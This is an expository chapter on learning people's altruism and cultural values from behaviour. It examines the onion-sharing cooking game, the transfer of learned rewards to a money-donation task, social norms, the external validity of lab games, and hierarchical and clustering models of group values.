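A good reputation is another kind of return. In the experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, helping rose from 37% to 74% when participants could build one. That was a different game, but putting those rates into the onion formula to test its sensitivity raises w from 0.82 to 1.35. An agent with the higher weight would give up more than its neighbour gained. Anonymity removes this motive only if participants believe they are anonymous.

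Less skilled players give up less when they share. A clumsy cook who would get only 2 from keeping an onion, and who shares 20% of the time, has a w of about 0.20. A program that assumes everyone gives up 3 would estimate 0.54, mistaking clumsiness for generosity. A generous player may also rarely share because they haven't worked out what the hatch is for. To separate skill from altruism, researchers could measure how fast each person cooks alone and use that to estimate how much that person gives up by sharing.

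People also can't respond to a need they haven't noticed. Suppose cooks notice their neighbour's difficulty only half the time, and share only when they do. If they share 20% of the time overall, they must share 40% of the time when they notice, which implies a w of about 0.86. A program that ignored attention would estimate w at 0.54.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes addressing this problem by having the robot ask for extra demonstrations in which people deliberately attend to the features they seem to have neglected. The method assumes that people have the same values in both sets of demonstrations, but choose more consistently on the features they are attending to. This seems well suited to teaching a robot a physical task. With altruism, though, telling people to watch their neighbour may have the side effect of suggesting that they ought to help.

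Beliefs about the partner can affect people's choices in ways other than through the size of the gain. People may think the partner is lazy, richer than they are, or a computer program. To separate these beliefs from w, researchers have to either ask about them or randomly vary what people are told.

Finally, people may share because there is a norm of sharing. The economist John List tested something close to this in 2007, with a dictator game in which some people could also take money from the other player. In the ordinary version, about seven in ten gave something. When they could also take a dollar, about a third gave, and even fewer gave when they could take up to five dollars. But many took less than they could have.

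A fixed weight on the other player's gain doesn't easily explain this. Someone who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing should still prefer it when they could also take money from the other player. A norm explains it more easily. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest thing a person can do, but when they could have taken money, leaving the other player alone seems decent. The experiment doesn't show whether people cared about the norm itself or only about how they would look, and some may have guessed from the options what the experimenter expected. But it suggests that gifts in a game without taking can make people seem to value a stranger's gain more than they do. The players in the cooking game could give onions through the hatch, but Oliveira and colleagues describe no way for them to steal any.

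### Inferring rules instead of weights

If people are following a norm, a program might do better to infer the norm directly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that ordinary people do this by assuming that everyone in a setting is subject to the same norms but has their own desires. Observations of many people can then count as evidence about one norm.

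Suppose a visitor to a foreign cafeteria thinks there is a 50% chance that people there are supposed to return their trays. Using invented figures, say a customer returns a tray 80% of the time if the norm exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. When someone returns a tray, the visitor's estimate rises to about 73%. When a second person leaves a tray on the table, it falls to about 43%. Then a third person tells the second one off. If people do that 40% of the time where the norm exists and 5% of the time where it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 86%.

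The scolding is the strongest evidence, even though it isn't itself an act of returning a tray. A program would miss it if it only compared how often people visited the tray rack, or if it had no feature for other people's reactions.

The study tested this account with 200 Americans, who read about a person leaving a tray in a restaurant and another dropping litter, and judged how likely various norms and desires were. On average, participants thought a norm less likely after somebody broke it, and more likely again after somebody else objected. Models that included both norms and desires predicted these judgements better than models with only one. This is good evidence about how people reason, but weaker evidence that their reasoning reaches true conclusions. Many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the study didn't test whether anyone could learn an unfamiliar one.

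In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave artificial agents a similar ability. Each agent pursues its own desires but assumes that most others follow a shared set of rules, which it infers by observing compliance and violations. In their simulations, newcomers learned the rules of an existing population, including rules for managing a common resource and for paying those who did work that benefited everyone. Groups whose members started with different beliefs about the rules also came to agree on them.

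Assuming that people share rules lets a program learn quickly, but it could mislead the program in a real community. If most people help because they are fond of their neighbours, the program may infer an obligation that none of them would recognise. It would also struggle where people disagree about the rule. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise a similar concern about an older method that learns duties from people's preferences between actions, because it assumes that everybody has the same preferences.

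To tell a rule from a weight, we can vary how much the neighbour gains. Suppose β is 1 and one community shares 20% of its onions because its members have a w of 0.54. In another, people have a w of 0 but follow a norm that makes sharing worth 1.61 to them, whatever the neighbour gains:

| Neighbour's gain from an onion | Sharing with a weight | Sharing with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 20% |
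| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 56% | 20% |

A flat rate of sharing isn't conclusive, because selfish and careless people would produce one too. A rule can also depend on need. If the rule is "help anyone who can't manage alone", sharing should jump at the point where the rule applies and change little on either side of it. Also varying what people expect of each other would give better evidence. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only while they think that others follow it and expect them to. If they learn that hardly anyone else shares and that nobody minds if they don't, the rule-followers should stop, while people who value the neighbour's gain should mostly continue.

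Oliveira and colleagues' recordings contain neither kind of variation. An onion was always worth a third of a soup, the bot could not reproach anyone, and the researchers do not report telling participants what other players had done. If the researchers repeated the experiment, they could make the neighbour's soups worth 5 points in some rounds and 20 in others, and tell a random half of the players that most people share.

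## Carrying a learned value into a new situation

When several reward functions fit what people did in one kitchen, a program can learn the wrong one and still behave perfectly there. The mistake appears only when something changes. Oliveira and colleagues changed the layout of the kitchen and then the task. In what they call first-order generalisation, an agent uses a learned reward function in a variation of the same task. In second-order generalisation, it uses the function in a different task that shares only abstract features with the original. This is harder, and closer to what an AI system would have to do to apply a community's values outside a game.

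### Six rearranged kitchens

The researchers made six new kitchens by moving the player, the onion store and the counters. The walk to the bridge is shorter than the walk to the stove in three of them, longer in two and about equal in one. Each agent kept the reward function it had learned in the original kitchen, with no further training. The Latino-trained agent had the higher Sharing Ratio (how rewarding it is to share an onion compared with cooking it) in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios where helping took fewer steps.

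The same two reward functions produced all six results, so the results aren't independent. A function that gives a high reward for an onion on the bridge will tend to do so wherever the bridge is. The chance that the Latino-trained agent would come out ahead in all six tests by luck is therefore higher than the 1 in 64 it would be if the tests were independent.

The ratio is also a poor guide to what an agent would do in a new kitchen. In the invented example from the previous chapter on the game, the walk to the bridge had four steps with an average reward of 0.45, and the ratio was 0.9. Suppose a new layout adds two steps worth 0.3 each. The average falls to 0.40 and the ratio to 0.8, but the total reward for the walk rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Agents act to maximize total reward over time, so the lower ratio doesn't show that an agent would help less in the new layout. The number of onions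 each agent passed in each kitchen would be more informative, but Oliveira and colleagues report only the ratios.

Two comparisons are missing, one with a program that only copied the players' moves and one with people. The main argument for inferring rewards is that a copying program should fail when the kitchen changes, and these six kitchens could have tested this. The participants played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows whether Latino players would still share more than White players when the bridge is far away.

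### From onions to money

The second test is called "Keep or Donate". The AI agent has some money and so does a poorer agent beside it. At each step, the AI agent either keeps its balance or gives the other agent one unit. Both have expenses at every step and receive a salary from time to time:

| | AI agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 5 units | 2 units |
| Expenses at each step | 1 unit (80% of the time) or 2 units (20%) | The same odds |
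| Salary | 5, 10 or 15 units, at random | 2 units |
| Time between salaries | 6, 8 or 10 steps, at random | Paid at the same steps |

Each episode lasts 100 steps. At each step, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has any money, plus a smaller reward if the other agent has any. The smaller reward is 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained agent, the values they had learned for the other chef holding an onion. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for an empty balance.

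The agents needed new training because the cooking game had not taught them how to manage a budget. They practised for 100,000 episodes with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Only the reward values came from the cooking game.

Over 100 test episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent. Both tended to give more when they had a lot of money and when the other agent had run out. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that the Latino-trained agent still gave more when they doubled the length of the episodes and, separately, when they made the larger expense rarer or more common.

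The researchers, not the agents, decided how features involving onions would carry over to money. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". They acknowledge making these choices by hand, and warn that hand-chosen features can introduce bias.

This choice is reasonable, but others were possible. The network also had a feature for whether the agent itself was holding an onion, which is a closer parallel to the other chef holding one. A different mapping could have given the agents different values for having money.

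After the mapping, the two agents differed only in their reward for a neighbour's solvency, which was 0.27 for one and 0.08 for the other. As long as both learn to play well, the agent with the higher reward should give at least as often as the other. So the result is good evidence that Q-learning worked, but much weaker evidence that a cultural value carried over from cooking to money.

### When the agents should give

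Oliveira and colleagues do not derive a rule for when their agents donate, so we work one out below from their published figures.

The AI agent's salary averages 10 units every 8 steps, or about 1.25 units a step, and its expenses average 1.2. That leaves it only about 0.05 units a step to spare, or 5 units over a whole episode. The other agent earns about 0.25 units a step and has the same expenses, so without help it can cover them for fewer than two steps in every eight. Together they earn 1.5 units a step and need 2.4, so the AI agent can't keep them both solvent for long, however generous it is.

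Suppose that the penalty applies at every step with an empty balance, and that the agent cares as much about later rewards as about immediate ones. A step without money then costs the agent 2, because it misses the reward of 1 and also pays the penalty of 1. A step in which the other agent has money is worth w, which is 0.27 or 0.08. (The task treats these values as altruism weights, although they began as positions on a scale between two extreme agents.) The agent should therefore donate when:

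2 × solvent steps it expects to lose < w × solvent steps the other agent expects to gain

Dividing by 2 gives the largest loss each agent will accept for every solvent step that the other agent gains:

| Agent | w | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 0 |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 4% of a step |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 13.5% of a step |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% of a step |

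For example, suppose a gift would keep the other agent solvent for one more step, but with a 10% chance that the giver would lose a step of solvency. The giver's expected loss is 0.2. The Latino-trained agent gives, because 0.27 is more than 0.2, and the White-trained agent does not, because 0.08 is less. Both would give if the chance were 2%, and neither would if it were 30%.

The two agents therefore behave differently only when the risk is between 4% and 13.5%. How often that happens depends on the salaries and expenses, which the researchers chose. Both agents would give nearly all the time if their salaries were huge, and wouldn't give much if they were always close to ruin. So we can learn little about the two groups of people from the size of the gap between the agents' donation rates.

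The penalty matters just as much, and it was not learned from the participants. Without it, the agent would lose only 1 from a step without money, and the thresholds would double to 8% and 27%. They would also double if the penalty applied only at the moment the balance reached zero, because another step without money would then add no penalty. With a penalty of 3, they would fall to 2% and about 7%. Even the "fully altruistic" agent counts a step without money as twice as bad for itself as for its neighbour, because the researchers penalised only its own empty balance.

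The agents might also give more than these thresholds suggest if they discount the future, as agents trained with Q-learning usually do. The paper doesn't state a discount rate. If each step counted for 10% less than the one before, a loss ten steps away would count for only about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent that had just received its salary would then give more readily, because the neighbour would benefit now and the agent's own loss would come later. None of these details should change which agent gives more.

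The calculation also explains why the agents gave more when they were rich and their neighbour was broke. A rich agent is less likely to need the unit it gives away, and a neighbour with nothing is more likely to need it soon. Any agent that valued its neighbour's solvency at all would tend to behave like this, so the agents did not learn the pattern from Latino or White participants.

The learned value also differs from a dislike of inequality, though the two could look alike. Once both balances are above zero, the agent gets the same reward whether it has 40 units and its neighbour has 10, or they have 25 each. It has a reason to give only if the gift might keep its neighbour from running out later. If an episode were about to end with both agents safe, the agent would gain nothing by moving money from the richer to the poorer. Many people would think the richer agent should share anyway.

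Even if the players had passed onions partly out of fairness, neither agent could show that fairness in the donation task, because the researchers described each agent's money only as some or none.

### Whether people's altruism carries over

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that nobody from either group played the donation task, so the donation result is an untested prediction about people. They suggest having Latino and White participants play it to see whether they behave as the agents predict. If they don't, the researchers say, the AI is "culturally misaligned".

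The prediction depends on people's altruism carrying over from onions to money. If Latino participants share more onions than White participants but donate no more money, an agent that has perfectly learned the difference in onion sharing will still be wrong about donations.

Some evidence suggests that altruism carries over to new situations. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand proposed in 2014 that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a stable willingness to give something up to benefit others. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports results from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, whose cooperation was stable across settings and over time. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, participants made ten kinds of decision. When decisions were anonymous, more generous people tended to be more trusting and trustworthy,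 but they were not more inclined to punish others for failing to cooperate.

These studies mostly compare one experimental decision with another. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared the same people's behaviour inside and outside the laboratory, and found that their behaviour outside it was harder to predict. An earlier version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), describes the experiment in detail. In London, 363 people took part in three sessions in one week. In the second, they played seven games for money, including dictator and trust games. As they left the third, each of them met somebody who needed a favour or was collecting money, without knowing that this was part of the experiment.

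When a research assistant asked for help, 88% of one group agreed to carry some boxes downstairs and 70% of another lent him their phone. Giving was less common, with 58% donating to a children's charity and 33% to an environmental one. But people's behaviour in the games barely predicted who would help. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of the 40 correlations between games and real situations was statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

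One possible explanation is that nobody is generous in general, although people did behave fairly consistently within the laboratory, where about two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in the games were significant. The samples were also small, with between 44 and 73 people in each real situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a weak relationship.

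Behaviour in games probably does have a weak relationship with behaviour elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier studies that compared the two, and found an average correlation of 0.14, with 39.7% of the correlations statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it.

Part of the trouble is that one act is a noisy measure of a person's altruism, since somebody may refuse to carry a box because they are late. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, recorded people's everyday helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but correlated substantially better with many acts combined. As a hypothetical example, if a game has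 a correlation of 0.14 with each act, and the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the game's correlation with the average of 14 acts is about 0.35.

This gives some support to the idea of a general disposition. It also suggests that a program should observe people on many occasions. In the cooking game, each participant made only about ten onion trips, all within one minute.

It is less clear what these correlations imply for groups. The Latino and White participants differed by about 0.41 standard deviations in the first round of the game. If that difference carried over to a new situation no better than differences between individuals do, the gap there would be only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.41 × 0.14), and researchers would need nearly 5,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The gap would probably be larger than this, because chance influences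 on individual behaviour mostly cancel out across a group. Even so, a difference in one game is weak evidence of a similar difference elsewhere.

### Why the setting matters

A game can predict real behaviour better if it resembles the real situation. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) started with an ordinary dictator game between students, then made it more like giving to charity by replacing the other student with a recipient in real need, having participants earn the money, and having them decide face to face. Later, as participants walked across a university square with €15 they had just received, a woman asked them to donate to a charity.

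The correlation between people's behaviour in the game and their donations rose sharply as the researchers added these elements. But the researchers also emailed participants a few weeks later with a link to information about volunteering, and the changes did not make the game any better at predicting who would show interest. People's generosity seems to carry over best between situations that are alike in the ways that matter to them.

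The cooking game and the donation task are not very similar in this sense. In the game, players gave up a little time to help someone who had called for help, and no money was at stake. In the donation task, the agent gives away money without being asked, and it may need that money to stay solvent. A person could easily be generous in the game but careful with money.

People in different cultures may also see different similarities between situations. Oliveira and colleagues give the example of the Maasai trust game mentioned earlier, which the anthropologist Lee Cronk reported in 2007. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The men who took part played differently when Cronk presented the game as a local kind of gift-giving.

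Presenting the game differently does not change the sums involved. A program that described the situation only by how much money each player had would therefore make the same prediction for both versions. To predict both correctly, it would need a feature for the kind of relationship the players think they are in. A researcher from outside the community might not know that this feature was needed, and people elsewhere might play both versions the same way.

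Mapping onions to "the resource" therefore involves a cultural assumption as well as a technical one, namely that members of both groups think of an onion in a game and money in a bank account as the same sort of thing when somebody else needs it. If one group sees giving an onion as a courtesy between workmates and giving money as a family matter, a value learned from how its members share onions will not apply to how they share money.

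### When a learned reward carries over

Even if people's values stay the same, a program may fail to carry them over because it has learned the wrong features. The right ones are hard to learn from a single kitchen. The network's inputs included the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. None of these moves in the original kitchen, so the agent's position relative to one determines its position relative to the others. Suppose the bridge is always three squares to the left of the stove. A reward for being at the bridge then fits the recordings as well as a reward for being three squares to the left of the stove. If someone moves the stove, an agent with the second reward may carry its onion to an empty stretch of counter.

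Another input recorded which of four squares the agent had reached on the shortest path from the store to the stove. This input has no obvious meaning in a kitchen where the path has six squares.

The remedy is to vary the features separately while the program is learning. This applies Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result about observing people in different environments. Oliveira and colleagues already have six more kitchens. If people played in all seven, the researchers could train the agents on six, compare the agents' behaviour with people's in the seventh, and repeat this until each kitchen had been left out once.

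A learned reward can also include things that helped to explain behaviour in the old environment but aren't part of what people want. In the earlier example, an extra reward for stepping up to the hatch had no effect until somebody put a crate in front of it. Similarly, adding 1 to the reward for every step makes no difference in a round that always lasts 60 seconds, but in a task that ends when the work is finished, it would reward the agent for working as slowly as possible.

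The scale of the learned rewards matters when designers add their own reward. Multiplying every learned reward by ten does not change which policy is best in the kitchen, so we cannot infer the right scale from the agents' best behaviour there. But the donation task combines the learned rewards with a fixed penalty of 1. If having money were worth 10 and the neighbour's having it were worth 2.7, the Latino-trained agent would accept a loss of about 25% of a step instead of 13.5%, and the White-trained agent about 7% instead of 4%. To avoid this dependence on scale, designers could express their penalties in the same terms as the learned rewards, for example by asking people how many lost soups would be as bad as having nothing.

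A program is therefore most likely to carry a learned value into a new task when people respond to the task's features in the same way as before, when those features varied independently during training, and when the designers add little of their own. Rearranging the kitchen meets these conditions much better than switching to money does.

### A test with people

To show that an agent can carry a cultural value into a new situation, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what people do in that situation. They could train agents on the cooking game, publish the agents' predictions for the donation task, and only then have new Latino and White participants do the task with real money. The two groups should have similar proportions of men and women, unlike those in the original study. Some participants should also play the cooking game on another day, so that researchers can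 check whether the people who share onions are the ones who give money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Latino-trained agent donates in 20% of steps and the White-trained agent in 10%. The human results could then mean quite different things:

| Latino participants donate | White participants donate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 11% | The difference carries over, and so do the amounts |
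| 35% | 25% | The difference carries over, but the Latino-trained agent is closer to both groups |
| 15% | 15% | The difference does not carry over |
| 10% | 20% | The difference reverses |

Only the first result would justify giving each group its own agent. In the second, White participants would be better off with the Latino-trained agent, because both agents give too little. Each agent should therefore predict its own group better than the other agent does, and better than an agent trained on everyone. If the agent trained on everyone does just as well, the program has learned something about people in general but nothing useful about how the groups differ.

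If the groups differ by as much as they did in the kitchen, the researchers would need about 95 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is half as large, they would need about 375 in each. Real decisions are worth the expense because people's descriptions of themselves may not be a good substitute. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested the questions behind the Global Preferences Survey on students in Tehran. The students' answers to hypothetical versions of the games predicted how they played, but their general statements about themselves predicted this only for altruism.

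The researchers could vary the donation task to find out what has carried over. In some episodes, one player could have four times as much money as the other, but both would have enough to last until the end. The agents would have no reason to give, so if people gave anyway, the agents would be missing a concern for fairness. In other episodes, the poorer player could ask for help, or the instructions could describe the money as a gift between friends. People from each community who had not seen the results could also judge which parts of the cooking game correspond to which parts of the donation task. If they disagreed with the researchers' mapping, the researchers could test the agents with both mappings.

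The test would need more than two groups and more than one new task. An agent that had learned nothing about culture would still put two groups in the right order half the time. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so a correct order would be hard to attribute to luck. The researchers should also include a task that involves neither food nor money, such as giving up time to teach somebody a skill, because a value that carries over only from food to money may not be general.

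## From many individuals to one group

Anyone who gives each community its own agent assumes that the community has one set of values to learn. Oliveira and colleagues make the narrower claim that each of their agents reflected its group's "average behavior". An average can be accurate even when few members of the group behave that way.

### What pooling does

Pooling people means fitting one reward function to all their traces (the short recordings of single onion trips) as if one person had made them. Suppose 100 cooks make ten onion trips each. Sixty pass the onion to their neighbour on 10% of trips, and the other forty pass it on 50%. If an onion is worth 3 and choice consistency is 1, as in the earlier examples, the altruism weight (w) is 0.27 for the sixty and 1 for the forty. Together the cooks pass 26% of their onions, so a program that pools them infers a w of 0.65, which isn't close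 to the weight of any of the 100 cooks.

The pooled weight reproduces the group's average in the original kitchen, but it may not do so elsewhere. If the neighbour's gain from an onion doubles to 6, the sixty will share 20% of the time and the forty 95%, for an average of 50%. An agent with the pooled w of 0.65 will share 71% of the time. The extra gain makes little difference to the sixty, who still prefer to keep the onion, and the forty can't increase their sharing much beyond 95%. But it is enough to make a cook with a weight between the two, who doesn't exist in this group, prefer to share.

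Pooling can also give some people more influence than others. IRL compares observed visits with expected visits, so if every trace counts equally, a cook who makes 15 trips counts three times as much as one who makes five. Suppose half of a community are fast cooks who each make 15 trips and share on 10% of them, and half are slow cooks who each make five trips and share on 30%. Averaging over people gives a sharing rate of 20%, which implies a w of 0.54, while averaging over traces gives a rate of 15%, which implies a w of 0.42.

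In a timed game, the number of traces each player produces depends on skill and on which trips the player prefers, since short trips leave time for more trips. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each trace's weight by the number of traces from the same person. Everyone then counts equally, but the estimate becomes noisier because a person with two trips has as much influence as one with twenty.

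### How much the two groups overlap

We can estimate from the published figures how well a group average would describe the participants in the cooking game. Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If sharing in Round 1 followed a bell curve in both groups, the difference between the two people would have an average of 0.10 onions per soup. Its standard deviation, which combines those of the two groups, would be:

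√(0.28² + 0.21²) = 0.35

The average difference is therefore about 0.29 standard deviations above zero. The Latino participant shares more in about 61% of pairs, and the White participant in the other 39%.

The bell curve fits these data poorly, though. Nobody can share fewer than zero onions, yet both standard deviations are larger than the averages of 0.24 and 0.14. Bell curves with these figures would put about 20% of Latino participants and 25% of White participants below zero. More likely, many people in both groups shared nothing and a few shared a lot.

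That would produce many ties. In an invented example, 45% of Latino and 60% of White participants share nothing, and those who do share are equally generous in both groups. The Latino participant then shares more in 44% of pairs, the White participant shares more in 29%, and both share nothing in 27%. An agent that always shared a little would be unlike most people in either group.

One minute of play is also a noisy measure of a person, which makes the groups overlap more. If a quarter of the variation in scores were chance, removing it would raise the bell-curve figure from 61% to about 63%. So even a much longer game would probably leave most of the overlap.

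### Individuals drawn from a group

A hierarchical model gives each person their own weights and treats these as draws from a distribution that belongs to the group. The program estimates the distribution and the individual weights together. When there is little data on someone, their estimated weights stay close to what is typical of the group, and as data accumulates the estimate depends more on their own record.

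If a cook passes none of her ten onions, her record alone would give her an infinitely low w, which ten trips are too few to justify. The 100 cooks have an average w of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.36. If the program uses a bell curve with those figures as its starting assumption, her most probable w is about 0.22. That estimate makes her less altruistic than most of the cooks, but it doesn't imply that she would never help anyone.

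Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed that people learn morality in roughly this way. In their model, an agent acts to maximize:

(1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × the sum of (α × welfare) over everyone else

Here γ is how much others count in total, and α is how much a particular person counts. In our terms, the agent's w towards that person is γα / (1 − γ), so when γ is a half, w is α.

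The agent has a weight for each kind of relationship and calculates a person's α by adding the weights of the relationships that apply, so it doesn't need to learn a separate α for everyone it meets. Besides the self, there are five kinds: kin, members of the same group, all people, those with whom the agent exchanges favours, and fellow members of a wider circle of cooperators. For example, if the weights were 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for group members and 0.1 for all people, a sister in the same group would have an α of 0.6, a stranger from the group 0.3, and an outsider 0.1. The agent can also have a special attachment to someone, which adds to that person's α.

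With this representation, a learner could tell apart the two towns in the earlier example, which had the same average w. It would also need less data, because once it has inferred that a woman puts a high weight on kin, it can predict how she will treat a cousin it has never seen.

To test whether a learner could infer these weights, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated two groups of ten agents. The learner watched agents decide whether to give up some welfare so that another agent would gain more, or choose which of two others should benefit. No two decisions were identical. The learner knew who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but had to infer who was exchanging favours.

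The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It soon inferred their weights accurately, but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. It quickly identified the wider circle of cooperators, but was slower and less accurate at working out which pairs were exchanging favours.

The simulated agents chose exactly as the learner assumed they would, so these results show that the inference is possible when the learner's assumptions are true. They are not evidence about how people learn. The simulation also had only two groups, whose values were similar. Some behaviour remains ambiguous even in this model. A person who occasionally helps outsiders may care about everyone, or may care mostly about their own group and happen to be fond of a few outsiders.

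### Whose values the learner adopts

Knowing what everyone values does not tell a learner what to value itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners move towards the values of the people they care about, which they call external alignment. Formally, the learner chooses its own weights to minimize:

the sum of (α × squared difference from that person's weights) over everyone

With the αs held fixed, the answer for any one weight is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to α. Suppose a child's mother puts a weight of 0.1 on all people and two neighbours each put 0.4. If the child's α is 3 for the mother and 0.5 for each neighbour, the child settles on 0.175. If the α for the mother is 1 instead, the child settles on 0.25.

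The αs change during learning, because whom the learner cares about depends on its values. A child may start out attached only to its mother. If she cares about her group, the child comes to care about the group's other members too, and its values then move closer to theirs. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to one caregiver ended up with that caregiver's weights, while those with a weak attachment ended up near their group's average.

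Averaging cannot produce values that nobody already holds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, and comes to put less weight on race.

Agents in the simulated societies initially cared mostly about kin and their own group. When 25% of agents in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, the societies came to favour impartial principles within three generations. At 15%, the change took many generations, and at 5% very little changed. When agents formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who were mostly from their own group, the change took about ten generations even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, the societies changed little or not at all, whatever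 the rate of attachment. The numbers of generations depend on the simulation's settings, so only the pattern is informative.

A child usually has a caregiver to become attached to first, but somebody has to choose a machine's starting attachments. If a machine's attachments were strongest to the people it observed most often, the people with the most traces would have the most influence, which would bring back the bias that pooling can have. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a machine's choice of values could depend partly on the people it interacts with or observes, but this doesn't settle how much each person should count.

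### Predicting people from eight answers

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied a hierarchical model to real people's answers from the Moral Machine, whose visitors each judged 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Their model describes the people and animals in each dilemma by 18 abstract features, such as being young, old or a doctor, and gives each visitor a weight for each feature. The larger the difference between the total weights on the two sides, the more likely the visitor is to choose the side with the higher total.

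Eight yes-or-no answers cannot determine 18 weights, so the model also uses what it has learned from other people, including which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who puts a high weight on saving babies probably also puts a high weight on saving pregnant women.

Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from a pool of 10,000, trained the model on each person's first eight answers and had it predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

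- one set of weights for everybody, with a separate weight for each type of character
- one set of weights for everybody, on the abstract features
- separate weights for each person, with nothing learned from anyone else

The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently as the sample grew. The first two of the simpler models also improved, but the third did not, because it could not use other people's answers to make predictions about an individual. Kim and colleagues think the hierarchical model outperformed the second because it allowed for individual differences, and the third because it learned from the group.

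This is good evidence for combining individual and group information when there is little data on each person, but it isn't evidence that cultures are the right groups, because Kim and colleagues treated each random sample as a single group. People may resemble each other enough for almost any group to help. Researchers could test whether culture adds anything by comparing a model that groups people by country with one that uses random groups of the same size.

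The answers also don't show altruism in the sense used here, since visitors gave up nothing whichever side they chose. A model that predicts whom people would save in a hypothetical crash may not predict how many onions they would give away. Kim and colleagues suggested trying the model on other kinds of moral dilemma but did not do so.

The model was not trained on response times, but its predictions were related to them. Across 22,451 judgements, 1,727 people in the United States tended to take longer over dilemmas where the model put the odds close to even. Response times could therefore help a program estimate weights, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference, but the cooking-game traces do not include them.

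### Groups without ethnic labels

In Kim and colleagues' model, someone has to decide in advance which people belong together. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, instead have the program group people whose choices suggest similar value systems (the relative importance they give to several values), whatever their background.

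Such a program could put everyone in one group, which would be simple but describe many people badly, or give everyone their own group, which would summarise nothing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balance two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts correctly, averaged over people, so someone who makes more choices doesn't count for more. Conciseness measures how different the groups are. It is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups would choose differently, so it is zero if two groups are duplicates. The program tries to maximize:

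conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

It searches as follows:

1. It starts with random weights for each group and a maximum number of groups.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices.
3. It adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better and to move the most similar groups apart. At the same time it refines a shared set of groundings, which define how well each option serves each value.
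4. It repeats the second and third steps. From time to time it also adds or removes a group or changes the weights at random, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre solution.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on a survey of 388 Swiss rail travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single value system predicted 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, and three systems, one for each group of travellers, predicted 84.5%. About 262 people cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Even the two most similar groups would have disagreed about roughly 43% of the choices.

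The program had no information about why people were travelling, but the groups partly reflected their reasons. Business travellers made up 23% of the time-saving group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost-saving group, compared with 8%. The researchers see this as a sign that the groups are realistic, which seems fair. But it also suggests that the program had partly grouped trips rather than people, because the same woman might pay for speed on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket when she goes shopping. In the cooking game, a program could similarly mistake a group of clumsy players for a group with distinctive values.

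The program also did not discover how many groups there were. In every setting the researchers tried, it used as many groups as it was allowed, up to 12. Two groups scored best on the formula, but the researchers preferred three because two predicted choices hardly any better than one. That choice is sensible, but it rests on the researchers' judgement because the data did not settle the number.

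The gain from grouping was also small compared with that from a different model. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted one flexible network to everyone's choices, without requiring it to represent the three values, and it matched about 96% of those choices. Some of this may be memorisation. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors came from describing routes by three values with fixed weights rather than from differences between travellers.

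### Groups that learn how to act

Cooking for a minute beside someone who needs help involves more decisions than choosing between two routes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions, learning a policy for each group as well as a value system. People compare pairs of trajectories, saying which they prefer overall and which serves each value better. The system learns values from these answers rather than from watching people act. During learning, it tries out its current policies and people compare the resulting trajectories, so their answers concern behaviour the system might adopt.

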